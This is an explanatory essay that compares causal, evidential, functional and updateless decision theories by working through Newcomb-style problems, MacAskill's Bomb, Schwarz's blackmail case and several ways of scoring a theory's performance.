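# How to rank decision theories: performance in simulated games and conceptual adequacy

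## The decision theories and the problems used to test them

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among options, given what an agent believes and wants. Scholars have worked on such rules since Pascal and Bernoulli, and the leading theories agree that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. They disagree about how to calculate it. This disagreement doesn't matter in everyday choices, but when another party can forecast the agent's choice, or a second agent runs the same reasoning, followers of different theories may act differently even if they agree on every fact and want the same things.

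The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first philosophical analysis in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in such cases has already put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to one-box. The agent's choice cannot change what she put there. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking only box B.

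### Expected utility and the meaning of "if"

A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome; the problems below express it in dollars. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the outcome would follow if she performed the act, and adds up the products. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write this as

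EU(a) = Σₒ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, x is what the agent has observed so far, and U(o) is the utility of o. The hooked arrow stands for "if the agent did a, o would happen". The rules of probability do not determine what that "if" means, and rival theorists interpret it differently. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on the philosopher James Joyce, who proved in 1999 that an agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will maximise expected utility. His proof leaves the interpretation of the arrow open. On Joyce's account, the rivals agree about how to value prospects but disagree about the standpoint from which to assess an act.

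Learning that an act occurred can give different results from supposing that it occurred, as an example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows. A woman must pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If an observer learns that she picked up the $1 bill, he should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she took the $100 bill and the observer wonders what would have happened had she taken the $1 bill, he should conclude that she would have been $99 poorer.

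### Evidential and causal decision theory

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent evaluates an act as if she had learned that she performs it. The formula is an ordinary conditional expectation:

EDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | act = a, observation = x]

In words: choose the act on which the expected outcome is best when one conditions on performing it. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing makes it 99% likely that the predictor filled box B, and two-boxing makes it 99% likely that she left it empty. The sums are:

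- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent therefore takes only box B. These are also the averages that one-boxers and two-boxers would earn over many rounds with such a predictor, whatever theory led them to their choice. One-boxers earn more on average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. However, EDT cannot evaluate one-boxing for an agent who is already certain that she will two-box, because a conditional expectation is undefined for an act of probability zero.

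Causal decision theory (CDT) relies on the operation do(act = a), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined precisely using causal graphs. In these graphs, every variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. The operation cuts every arrow that leads into the act, sets the act to a, and recalculates only the variables downstream of the act.

CDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(act = a), observation = x]

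CDT chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition causes both her act and the forecast. An EDT agent who conditions on one-boxing treats it as evidence about her disposition, and therefore about the forecast, so her probability that box B is full rises. The do operation removes the disposition's influence on the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the forecast. If p is the CDT agent's probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 to her and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every value of p, so she takes both boxes and usually finds box B empty.

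Defenders of two-boxing often appeal to dominance, the principle that an agent should not choose an option if another does better in every state of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone applying this principle has already decided what to hold fixed. Two-boxing dominates if we hold fixed the contents of box B, but one-boxing dominates if we hold fixed the match between forecast and act. Their reply removes dominance as a neutral argument against one-boxing, though it does not show that one-boxing is right.

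### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, kept the causal theorist's surgery on a graph but made the cut in a different place. They think of an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. The same function can run in more than one place. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, although neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call two events subjunctively dependent when both depend on the output of the same function, whether or not one causes the other. A coincidental similarity doesn't count, so if both calculators happen to be pink, replacing the first with a green one would leave the second pink.

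Functional decision theory (FDT) uses this relation where CDT uses causation:

FDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P stands for the agent's probabilities, and G for a graph whose arrows show logical as well as causal dependence. FDT tells the agent to choose the output of her decision function that would have the best consequences wherever that function is computed or predicted. A good predictor's model of the agent contains something like a second copy of her function. When the FDT agent supposes that the function returns "one-box", she therefore supposes a matching change in the forecast, and she calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. She thinks it makes no sense to vary her decision while keeping an accurate forecast of it fixed, but she does not believe that her act sends a signal into the past.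 Supposing that a function has an output it does not in fact have requires a logical counterfactual, and nobody yet has a satisfactory formal account of logical counterfactuals.

### Policies and the transparent boxes

Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem makes both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The condition "on seeing both boxes full" keeps the problem coherent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that without it, a contrary agent who one-boxes only when box B is empty would falsify every forecast.

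An agent who sees that box B is full, and updates on this, has nothing more to infer about its contents. CDT and EDT agents both compare $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only box B, so they take both. The predictor foresees this, so these agents almost always find box B empty.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and death would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would see anything to gain by paying, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. Some philosophers would pay the driver but still take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing,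 since the hitchhiker story draws attention to death and the debt to one's rescuer, while the story with the boxes draws attention to the money the agent could leave behind.

Agents escape the trap if they choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation they might make. The transparent problem has two possible observations and two acts, so there are four policies. At 99% accuracy, the policies yield these averages.

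| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

An agent who compares these figures before she looks will adopt the policy in the top row and then leave the $1,000 behind when she finds box B full.

Wei Dai joined the choice of policies to the logical counterfactual in his updateless decision theory, which he published in 2009 on the internet forum LessWrong. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe how it would run on a graph. The agent's algorithm is one node. Set that node to each available policy in turn, work out the expected utility each time, and keep the policy with the highest. The agent then performs whatever act this policy assigns to what she observes. A LessWrong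 essay, *Logical counterfactuals are brittle use conditionals*, contains the formula for this standard version under the name updateless causal decision theory (UCDT). In slightly simplified notation:

UCDT: choose the policy π that maximises Σₒ U(o) · P("UCDT outputs π" □→ o)

The boxed arrow is the logical counterfactual "if the algorithm's output were π, o would result". Under this rule, an agent chooses the policy that, judged by its prior beliefs, would have the best consequences if its algorithm output that policy. Updateless evidential decision theory (UEDT) replaces the counterfactual with a conditional probability, P(o | "UEDT outputs π").

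The words "prior beliefs" matter because, as MacDermott and colleagues observe, an agent who chooses among policies but still conditions on her observation gains nothing. Given that box B is full, every policy of taking both boxes when she sees it full again looks $1,000 better than taking only box B. She also has to leave the observation out of the calculation.

The names vary between authors. MacDermott and colleagues use "updateless CDT" for a theory whose followers choose policies but consider only physical causation, so they defect against a copy of themselves. UCDT as defined above corresponds to what they call FDT. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares published selects an act for the current observation instead of a whole policy. MacDermott and colleagues warn against confusing this with updating on that observation.

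### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the payoffs, from best to worst, the temptation (for defecting alone), the reward (for mutual cooperation), the punishment (for mutual defection) and the sucker's payoff (for cooperating alone). Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the payoffs are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing, and the other player is a psychological twin in a separate room who reasons in exactly the same way.

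These payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems share a structure. A CDT agent who gives probability p to her twin's cooperation expects p × $1,000,000 from cooperating and $1,000 more from defecting. She therefore defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her own cooperation is strong evidence that her twin will cooperate. FDT and UCDT agents cooperate because the same function determines both choices. Twins who both follow EDT, FDT or UCDT get $1,000,000 each.

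In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) have their FDT agent cooperate with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. The LessWrong essay's author objects that they never explain why an approximation would suffice. Two agents with limited computing power who both aim at the ideal theory will take different shortcuts, so strictly speaking they run different functions. Intervening on one function then doesn't change the other, and UCDT agents defect. Conditional probabilities fall more gradually as similarity declines, so UEDT agents can still cooperate with a near-copy. The objection doesn't apply to exact copies, but it has force for near-copies as long as nobody can say how similar two algorithms must be for one to depend on the other. Levinstein and Soares themselves grant that a full FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms.

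### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking and cancer are correlated, but there is no predictor. The problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% develop the cancer. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

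The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper saw that an EDT agent's beliefs here can match those in Newcomb's problem, with "smoke" in place of "take both boxes" and "survive" in place of "box B is full". If smoking and the lesion always go together, as they do in the model that Yudkowsky and Soares build for the EDT agent, the conditional expectations are again $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so the agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes, since smoking cannot give her a lesion. An FDT agent also smokes, although she and the EDT agent both take one box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor in that problem models the agent's decision function, but the lesion does not, so a different output of the function would leave her risk of cancer unchanged. The same reasoning leads a UCDT agent to smoke.

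It is doubtful that EDT agents really refrain from smoking. In his 1984 "tickle defence", Ellery Eells argued that the lesion can influence a deliberating agent only through her desires. If she notices the craving, she already has whatever evidence it provides about the lesion, and smoking adds none. On that version of EDT she smokes, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she then two-boxes in Newcomb's problem too. They also object that if a population of EDT agents refrained, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that deters them could not exist. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. The LessWrong essay goes further and argues that where the tickle defence fails, the agent has no genuine choice. It would therefore be unwise to base much of a ranking on this case. The same caution applies to UEDT, which MacDermott and colleagues think differs from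 FDT only on similarly questionable problems.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov describes an honest predictor who tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. UCDT and UEDT agents choose using their prior probabilities, so they pay. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents update on tails and refuse, at least when the offer is made only once. If the predictor repeats the offer, paying now can raise the chance of getting $10,000 next time, so even a CDT agent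 may have reason to pay.

This is a harder test for updateless theories than the transparent boxes are. There, an agent who leaves the $1,000 in box A gets a million, whereas an agent who pays here loses $100 and would have been rewarded only if the toss had gone the other way. Intuitions also depend on how the problem is described. According to a short LessWrong entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks most people favour paying once they picture the predictor as a regular part of the environment, and Nesov remarked that the slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could be read as advice to refuse. FDT's answer depends on whether P in its formula represents the agent's beliefs from before the toss or from after it.

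### The verdicts side by side

The table shows what followers of each theory do when they face each problem once. An asterisk marks an entry where authors disagree about what the theory implies, or where the formula leaves room for disagreement.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes (and hitchhiker) | Exact copy | Smoking lesion | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box (do not pay) | Defect | Smoke | Refuse |
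| EDT | One-box* | Two-box (do not pay) | Cooperate | Refrain* | Refuse |
| FDT | One-box | One-box (pay) | Cooperate | Smoke | Pay* |
| UCDT | One-box | One-box (pay) | Cooperate | Smoke | Pay |
| UEDT | One-box | One-box (pay) | Cooperate | Refrain* | Pay |

The FDT and UCDT entries for problems with a predictor rest on the assumption that she models the agent's function closely enough for her forecast to depend on its output. If she is only a good judge of psychology, the doubt about near-copies applies here too. The LessWrong essay's author thinks that a UCDT agent might then take both boxes.

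Even if people agreed on the entries, they could still disagree about which row is best. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. *Logical counterfactuals are brittle use conditionals* denies that any objective measure of performance exists, because UCDT and UEDT are each correct by their own standards.

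One way to rank the theories is to have agents that follow them play such problems repeatedly, against predictors and each other, and compare the payoffs. The other is to examine how accurately each theory models a deciding agent's relation to her environment, including any predictors and copies of her.

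## Whether single choices, policies or agent designs are being ranked

Anyone ranking these theories first has to settle what a decision theory is for. It might identify the rational act in an agent's current situation, the policy or general disposition that is best for her to have, or the algorithm an engineer should build into an agent. A theory can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, and much of the argument over FDT is between people who have different purposes in mind.

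William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) separates these questions using two terms from moral philosophy: a criterion of rightness, which is the standard an act must meet to be right, and a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing, and also that people do more good if they keep their promises without calculating. Some theories, such as Hooker's rule-consequentialism, judge acts only indirectly. Hooker's theory evaluates sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so a right act need not have the best consequences.

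MacAskill complains that he can't tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares are assessing single choices, policies or agent designs. Some passages compare how much the followers of each theory earn, and others compare average payoffs when an agent faces one problem repeatedly. He reads them as mostly looking for the best procedure to run, whereas philosophers usually propose CDT and EDT as criteria for evaluating acts.

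### The transparent boxes, ranked three ways

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows how a ranking can depend on whether we rank acts or policies. If we rank acts by what they would bring about now, an agent who sees the million in box B does $1,000 better by taking both boxes. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, adds that the same is true if she sees that box B is empty. If we instead rank policies by their average payoff, as judged before the forecast, the best policy includes leaving the $1,000 when box B is full.

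An engineer has more to consider, because her agent will face other problems too. If a rich eccentric gave $1,000,000 to every agent that ran CDT, CDT would be the most profitable algorithm to install, even though two-boxing would remain the worse policy in Newcomb's problem. She also needs an algorithm that her agent can run. MacAskill says he is glad that he follows none of the standard theories, since his brain could not do the calculations.

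A person's choice among decision theories also depends on when they choose and what they know. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be pleased that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the daughter's circumstances. If he didn't know what a long-dead predictor had put in some opaque boxes, he would hope that his child followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, because she would then take both boxes and gain the extra $1,000.

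These answers are consistent. Defenders of CDT and FDT can both accept that the agent would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes now, that people disposed to do so usually find box B empty, and that engineers should generally build agents that leave the $1,000. They disagree about whether "rational" applies to the act that would make her richer now or to the act that belongs to the better policy.

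MacAskill's own proposal, global CDT, applies the same standard to everything, so acts, dispositions and rules are each right if they have the best expected causal consequences. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act, even though it is right to be a cooperator if you will play again or if others can tell what you are like. Payoffs from repeated games are good evidence about dispositions and designs, because they include the effect of an agent's character on the situations she meets, but they can't settle which act is rational once she is in one of those situations.

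### MacAskill's Bomb

MacAskill also devised Bomb, a case in which the difference between the best act and the best policy can be fatal to the agent. The agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent's choice. If the simulation chose Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left; otherwise she put nothing there. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

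CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, knowing that she will burn. She reasons that if her function returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

To score the two policies, let D be the number of dollars the agent would pay to avoid burning to death. An agent disposed to take Left even when she sees a bomb will find one there only if the predictor errs, so she loses D with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise loses nothing. An agent disposed to take Right when she sees a bomb almost always loses $100. Judged before the forecast, Left is the better policy if D is less than about $10²⁶. The table sets D at $1 trillion.

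| Policy on seeing a bomb in Left | Average loss, judged before the forecast | Loss once she has read the note |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0.000000000001 | $1 trillion |
| Take Right | About $100 | $100 |

The note reverses the ranking. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain about the state of the world and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. FDT violates this principle here. Some object that a good reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that she is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a version of the principle for near-certainty would work equally well.

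One commenter on MacAskill's essay asks what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she will take Left, and the predictor will leave that box empty. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and the forecast never depended on how she would respond to a bomb. Updateless agents would take Right, and MacAskill's objection would no longer apply. His argument therefore requires the simulated agent to see a bomb too.

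The agent also has to be certain of the predictor's error rate. Another commenter remarks that an agent who sees the bomb is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have met one of its rare errors. This doubt affects the policy's score too. Suppose that, before the forecast, the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor plants a bomb for everyone. With D at $1 trillion, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of $1,000, against $100 for taking Right, so even an updateless agent would take Right. Bomb is therefore a poor guide to what FDT agents would do in realistic situations, but it still tests the principle, because MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubt.

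### Schwarz's blackmailer

Schwarz makes a similar charge using an ordinary case of blackmail. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay. According to FDT, he should refuse, because the blackmailer would probably not have threatened someone who refuses to pay. Schwarz objects that the victim can no longer avoid being threatened.

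Philosophers have long accepted that an irrational disposition can benefit the agent who has it. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to infer from this benefit that the resulting act is rational. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* says more bluntly that nobody disputes that one-boxers are better off on average, but that decision theory is about something else.

The example depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin is as bad for the victim as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer makes a threat only when he expects payment. If he is wrong 1% of the time, a person disposed to refuse loses $10,000 on average, while a person disposed to pay loses about $1. An FDT agent who calculated these losses from before the threat would therefore pay. Refusing is better only if the error rate is below about one in a million. Schwarz's "extremely reliable"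 blackmailer may meet this condition, but FDT agents do not always refuse blackmail.

Schwarz grants that an engineer might want an agent that refuses, but she could get one without FDT by giving a CDT agent enough pride that it would rather be ruined than submit. Similarly, a CDT agent that cared about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Such agents would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like it almost never arise. This matters for any ranking by payoffs, because two designs with different theories and different values can behave identically. The argument doesn't extend to purely selfish agents, which Schwarz accepts might do better over their lifetimes with FDT.

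His other example, Procreation, shows that FDT does not simply rank an agent's own dispositions. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't procreate", the man would probably not exist, so an FDT agent has children and is miserable. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents here. The comparison is imperfect, since the happier CDT agent owes his existence to a father who followed FDT. But the example does show that when FDT agents suppose a different output, they suppose it for everyone who runs the function, including people whose choices they could never have influenced.

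Schwarz himself says the blackmail case is not much of an argument. He thinks it is insane to refuse to pay, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

### Whether the moment of choice needs its own standard

Abram Demski, an FDT proponent who commented on MacAskill's draft, defends a single standard for procedures, policies and acts. The best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should consist of the best acts. Demski ranks policies by their expected utility under the prior probabilities that define the problem. On this measure, taking Left is optimal, and an agent that has identified the best policy doesn't need a separate theory of acts. He also points out that CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would choose FDT over their own theories in many of the cases that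 Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, whereas FDT agents would keep FDT.

MacAskill tries to refute this measure with an example about sandwiches. Someone's prior was that he prefers avocado to hummus, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that the measure implies this person should choose avocado. Demski replies convincingly that a policy can assign different sandwiches to different discoveries, and that "take whichever I turn out to like" has a higher prior score than "take avocado regardless". Agents who choose by the prior can therefore still use what they learn. Their choices differ from those of ordinary agents only in problems such as Bomb, where how they would respond to an observation affects how likely they are to make it.

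The argument from self-endorsement is weaker. If an agent would want to adopt a rule, then adopting it is rational, but we need another premise to conclude that every act under the rule is rational too. Utilitarianism has the same gap. Some utilitarians believe that people would do more good if they stopped thinking like utilitarians, and few philosophers think this refutes the theory.

The rule an agent would want in advance also depends on when she is choosing and which decision theory she follows. In Bomb, the predictor is long dead. Unless a CDT agent suspects that she is herself the simulation, she knows that nothing she does now can affect the forecast, so even before she looks, she has no causal reason to commit to Left. An EDT agent who hadn't looked would commit to Left, because her commitment would be evidence that the box is empty. Demski's measure scores a policy as if the agent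 chose it before the predictor acted. A CDT defender can ask why that score should guide an agent who may never have been in a position to choose then.

Selfish agents are a further difficulty. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb, so that the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she cares only about what happens to herself, she can reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation and that Left will burn her if she is real, so she takes Right. A commenter on MacAskill's essay argues that updateless theories cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because they assign utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in the history is "me". Many people plausibly have such values. Another commenter replies that even this agent would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. That may be true, but she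 has not bound herself, and the two commenters eventually agree that Right would then be rational for her.

### Whether it matters that the bomb is so unlikely

Demski's other reply is that, by the terms of the problem, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an FDT agent will do better than a CDT or EDT agent. He compares an FDT agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds that favorable and then says it was irrational to place it. He adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they handle that whole process. Because Bomb includes an error rate, it could have turned out differently, and the score should include those other outcomes.

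This is a good defence of the policy. Bomb doesn't show that FDT agents usually do badly, because almost none of them would ever burn. But unlike a gambler who has lost and can no longer withdraw the bet, the agent in front of the boxes can still take Right and live. She is more like someone who lost a bet made on trust and now has to decide whether to pay. Good odds explain why it was sensible to make the bet, but not why she should pay when nobody can make her.

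The low probability of a predictor error can't be the whole defence of taking Left in Bomb. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure with lower stakes and a far higher probability of loss: a fair coin lands tails half the time, and an updateless agent then pays $100 and gets nothing in return. If paying is rational there, it must be because the prior is the right standpoint, which would also support taking Left with less accurate predictors, as long as the stakes were low enough. Demski seems to recognise this when he says that FDT gives the prior primary importance and that CDT and EDT give it none. CDT and EDT treat a bare choice between a bomb and a $100 fee as the same problem as Bomb, while FDT treats it as a different problem because nobody has made a forecast.

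### The 2019 exchange on criteria and procedures

The distinction between criteria and procedures became central to an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2019. In a thread titled *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a reader asked Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), why academic decision theorists were sceptical of the institute's theories. Shlegeris, speaking for himself and not for MIRI, said he understood MacAskill's and Schwarz's criticisms but found them unpersuasive. He guessed that academics cared less than he did about which theory would lead to good outcomes if someone built an agent that used it.

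A participant sympathetic to CDT replied that most academics weren't asking that question. He used R_CDT for the claim that an act is rational only if it can be expected to cause the largest increase in value, and P_CDT for an algorithm that always outputs such acts. Philosophers who accept R_CDT generally don't think anyone should build agents that run P_CDT, since other agents would often cause better results. On his rough description of the rival criterion, R_UDT, an act is rational only if it would have been chosen by the procedure that produces the most expected value when an agent follows it throughout her life. He thought both criteria would lead an engineer to build agents who one-box, in which case the engineer can often ignore the dispute. He later became less sure that both criteria would always lead to the same design.

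A defender of MIRI's approach denied that its researchers had confused the two questions. He wrote that they were mainly interested in the criterion and belonged to what the philosopher Preston Greene calls "success-first" decision theory. He also argued that R_CDT has an awkward result when an agent applies it to her own future. A CDT agent who can rewrite herself will adopt a rule, which writers on LessWrong call "son-of-CDT", that responds to forecasts the rewriting can influence and ignores forecasts based on her earlier self. The defender found this division by date arbitrary and asked why anyone would not adopt an updateless theory instead. His opponent disagreed that it was arbitrary, and doubted that the elegance of a procedure is evidence for the criterion that recommends it.

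By the end, they had reduced the disagreement to two principles. The first, close to Guaranteed Payoffs, forbids acts that will definitely make things worse. The second rules out any criterion that would require agents to stop following it. R_CDT satisfies the first and violates the second, and R_UDT does the opposite. The CDT sympathiser gave more weight to the first principle, but admitted that he had little to support this beyond intuition. The defender asked what could justify that weight other than the principle's usefulness. Another participant suggested that there may be no single correct criterion, just as Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system has every property we would want.

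Both sides of the exchange agreed that agents with updateless dispositions often earn more. The CDT sympathiser could accept any result of that kind and still hold that the profitable disposition sometimes produces irrational acts. Payoffs can't test that claim, and the exchange didn't decide between the theories.

### Reading the theories as accounts of commitment

Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), tries to use this agreement to end the stalemate. Everyone accepts that it can be good to bind oneself in advance, for example to refuse a blackmailer who can predict refusals. Schmied proposes a general version, the "great commitment", which is to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to do. An agent who has made it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, although she wishes she could keep the money.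 On this view, decision theory can remain the theory of which acts are rational, while updateless theories describe how we should make our future selves act irrationally.

Schmied also rewrites Bomb so that the predictor forecasts specifically how the agent would respond to seeing a bomb in Left, which removes the doubt about what the simulated agent sees. The right box now holds a glitter bomb that would take the agent a few hours to clean up. She cries, reaches for the glitter, and finally takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied presents her choice as understandable in the way keeping a terrible promise is, and he leaves it to psychology whether a real person could do it.

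Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it calls for a choice against her current preferences. Some of these arguments begin, as MacAskill's does, by evaluating acts and procedures separately.

Schmied thinks his proposal covers more cases than global CDT does. Suppose an agent never anticipated counterfactual mugging. When the predictor asks her for $100, she learns that the coin was always bound to land tails. No disposition she could form now would earn her anything, so global CDT gives her no reason to pay. But if she has made the great commitment, she asks what it would have been good to commit to before she learned about the coin, and she pays.

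However, an agent who makes the commitment today cannot change what a predictor learned about her yesterday. Schmied replies that nobody has predicted real people in enough detail for this to matter. That is reasonable advice for his readers, but Bomb stipulates such a predictor, so an agent with only causal reasons to commit would need to have done so before the simulation ran. A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critique from June 2026, raises a related question about whether FDT and CDT are compared fairly. Defenders of FDT often compare an agent who can decide to follow FDT with a CDT agent who has no way to bind himself. Deciding to follow FDT is itself a way of binding oneself, and the commenter asks why the CDT agent may not use another. If he may, some of FDT's advantage in such comparisons comes from the extra option and not from the theory.

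Wei Dai, who first published updateless decision theory, objected to Schmied's proposal. He didn't want to concede that an agent should force her future selves to be irrational while there was still hope for a more elegant account in which she should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. This would preserve FDT's practical advice but give up the claim Yudkowsky and Soares set out to defend, that FDT corrects CDT's account of the rational act. Schmied doesn't believe this compromise is the final truth either. In his series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full theory needs metaphysical claims, and that these claims are true. In his view, anyone who calls it correct to take Left has to hold that the scene in front of the agent, with the bomb in plain sight, is in some sense almost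 certainly not real.

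## What it means for a decision theory to win

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT partly by arguing that its followers end up with more money than followers of CDT or EDT. Checking this claim requires choosing a measure of success, and in Newcomb's problem some measures favour one-boxing and others two-boxing.

### Five ways to keep score

A performance measure is a rule that turns the payoffs of a theory's followers into a score for the theory. Let a be an act, and let k be a circumstance, meaning a full description of how the outcomes depend causally on what the agent does. Newcomb's problem has two circumstances: box B is full, or it is empty. U(a, k) is the payoff of act a in circumstance k. The main candidates are:

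- Money actually received: U(a, k) for the act the agent in fact performed and the circumstance she was in fact in.
- Expected payoff given the act: Σₖ P(k | a) · U(a, k). EDT agents maximise this.
- Expected payoff caused by the act: Σₖ P(k) · U(a, k). CDT agents maximise this.
- Expected payoff of the policy from the prior: Σₖ P₀(k | π) · U(π, k), where π is a policy and P₀ represents the agent's beliefs before the forecast and before any observation.
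- Average payoff of a theory's followers: the total they receive, divided by their number.

The two formulas for an act's expected payoff follow the philosopher Ian Wells in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. The table applies all five measures to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The agent's probability that box B is full is p.

| Measure | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Higher score |
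|---|---|---|---|
| Money received if box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two-boxing |
| Money received if box B is empty | $0 | $1,000 | Two-boxing |
| Expected payoff given the act | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-boxing |
| Expected payoff caused by the act | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | Two-boxing |
| Expected payoff of the policy from the prior | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-boxing |
| Average payoff of followers | $990,000 (EDT) | $11,000 (CDT) | One-boxing |

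Two-boxing scores higher if we hold the contents of box B fixed, and lower if we let them vary with the agent's act, policy or theory. If the predictor were right only half the time, two-boxing would score $1,000 higher on every measure.

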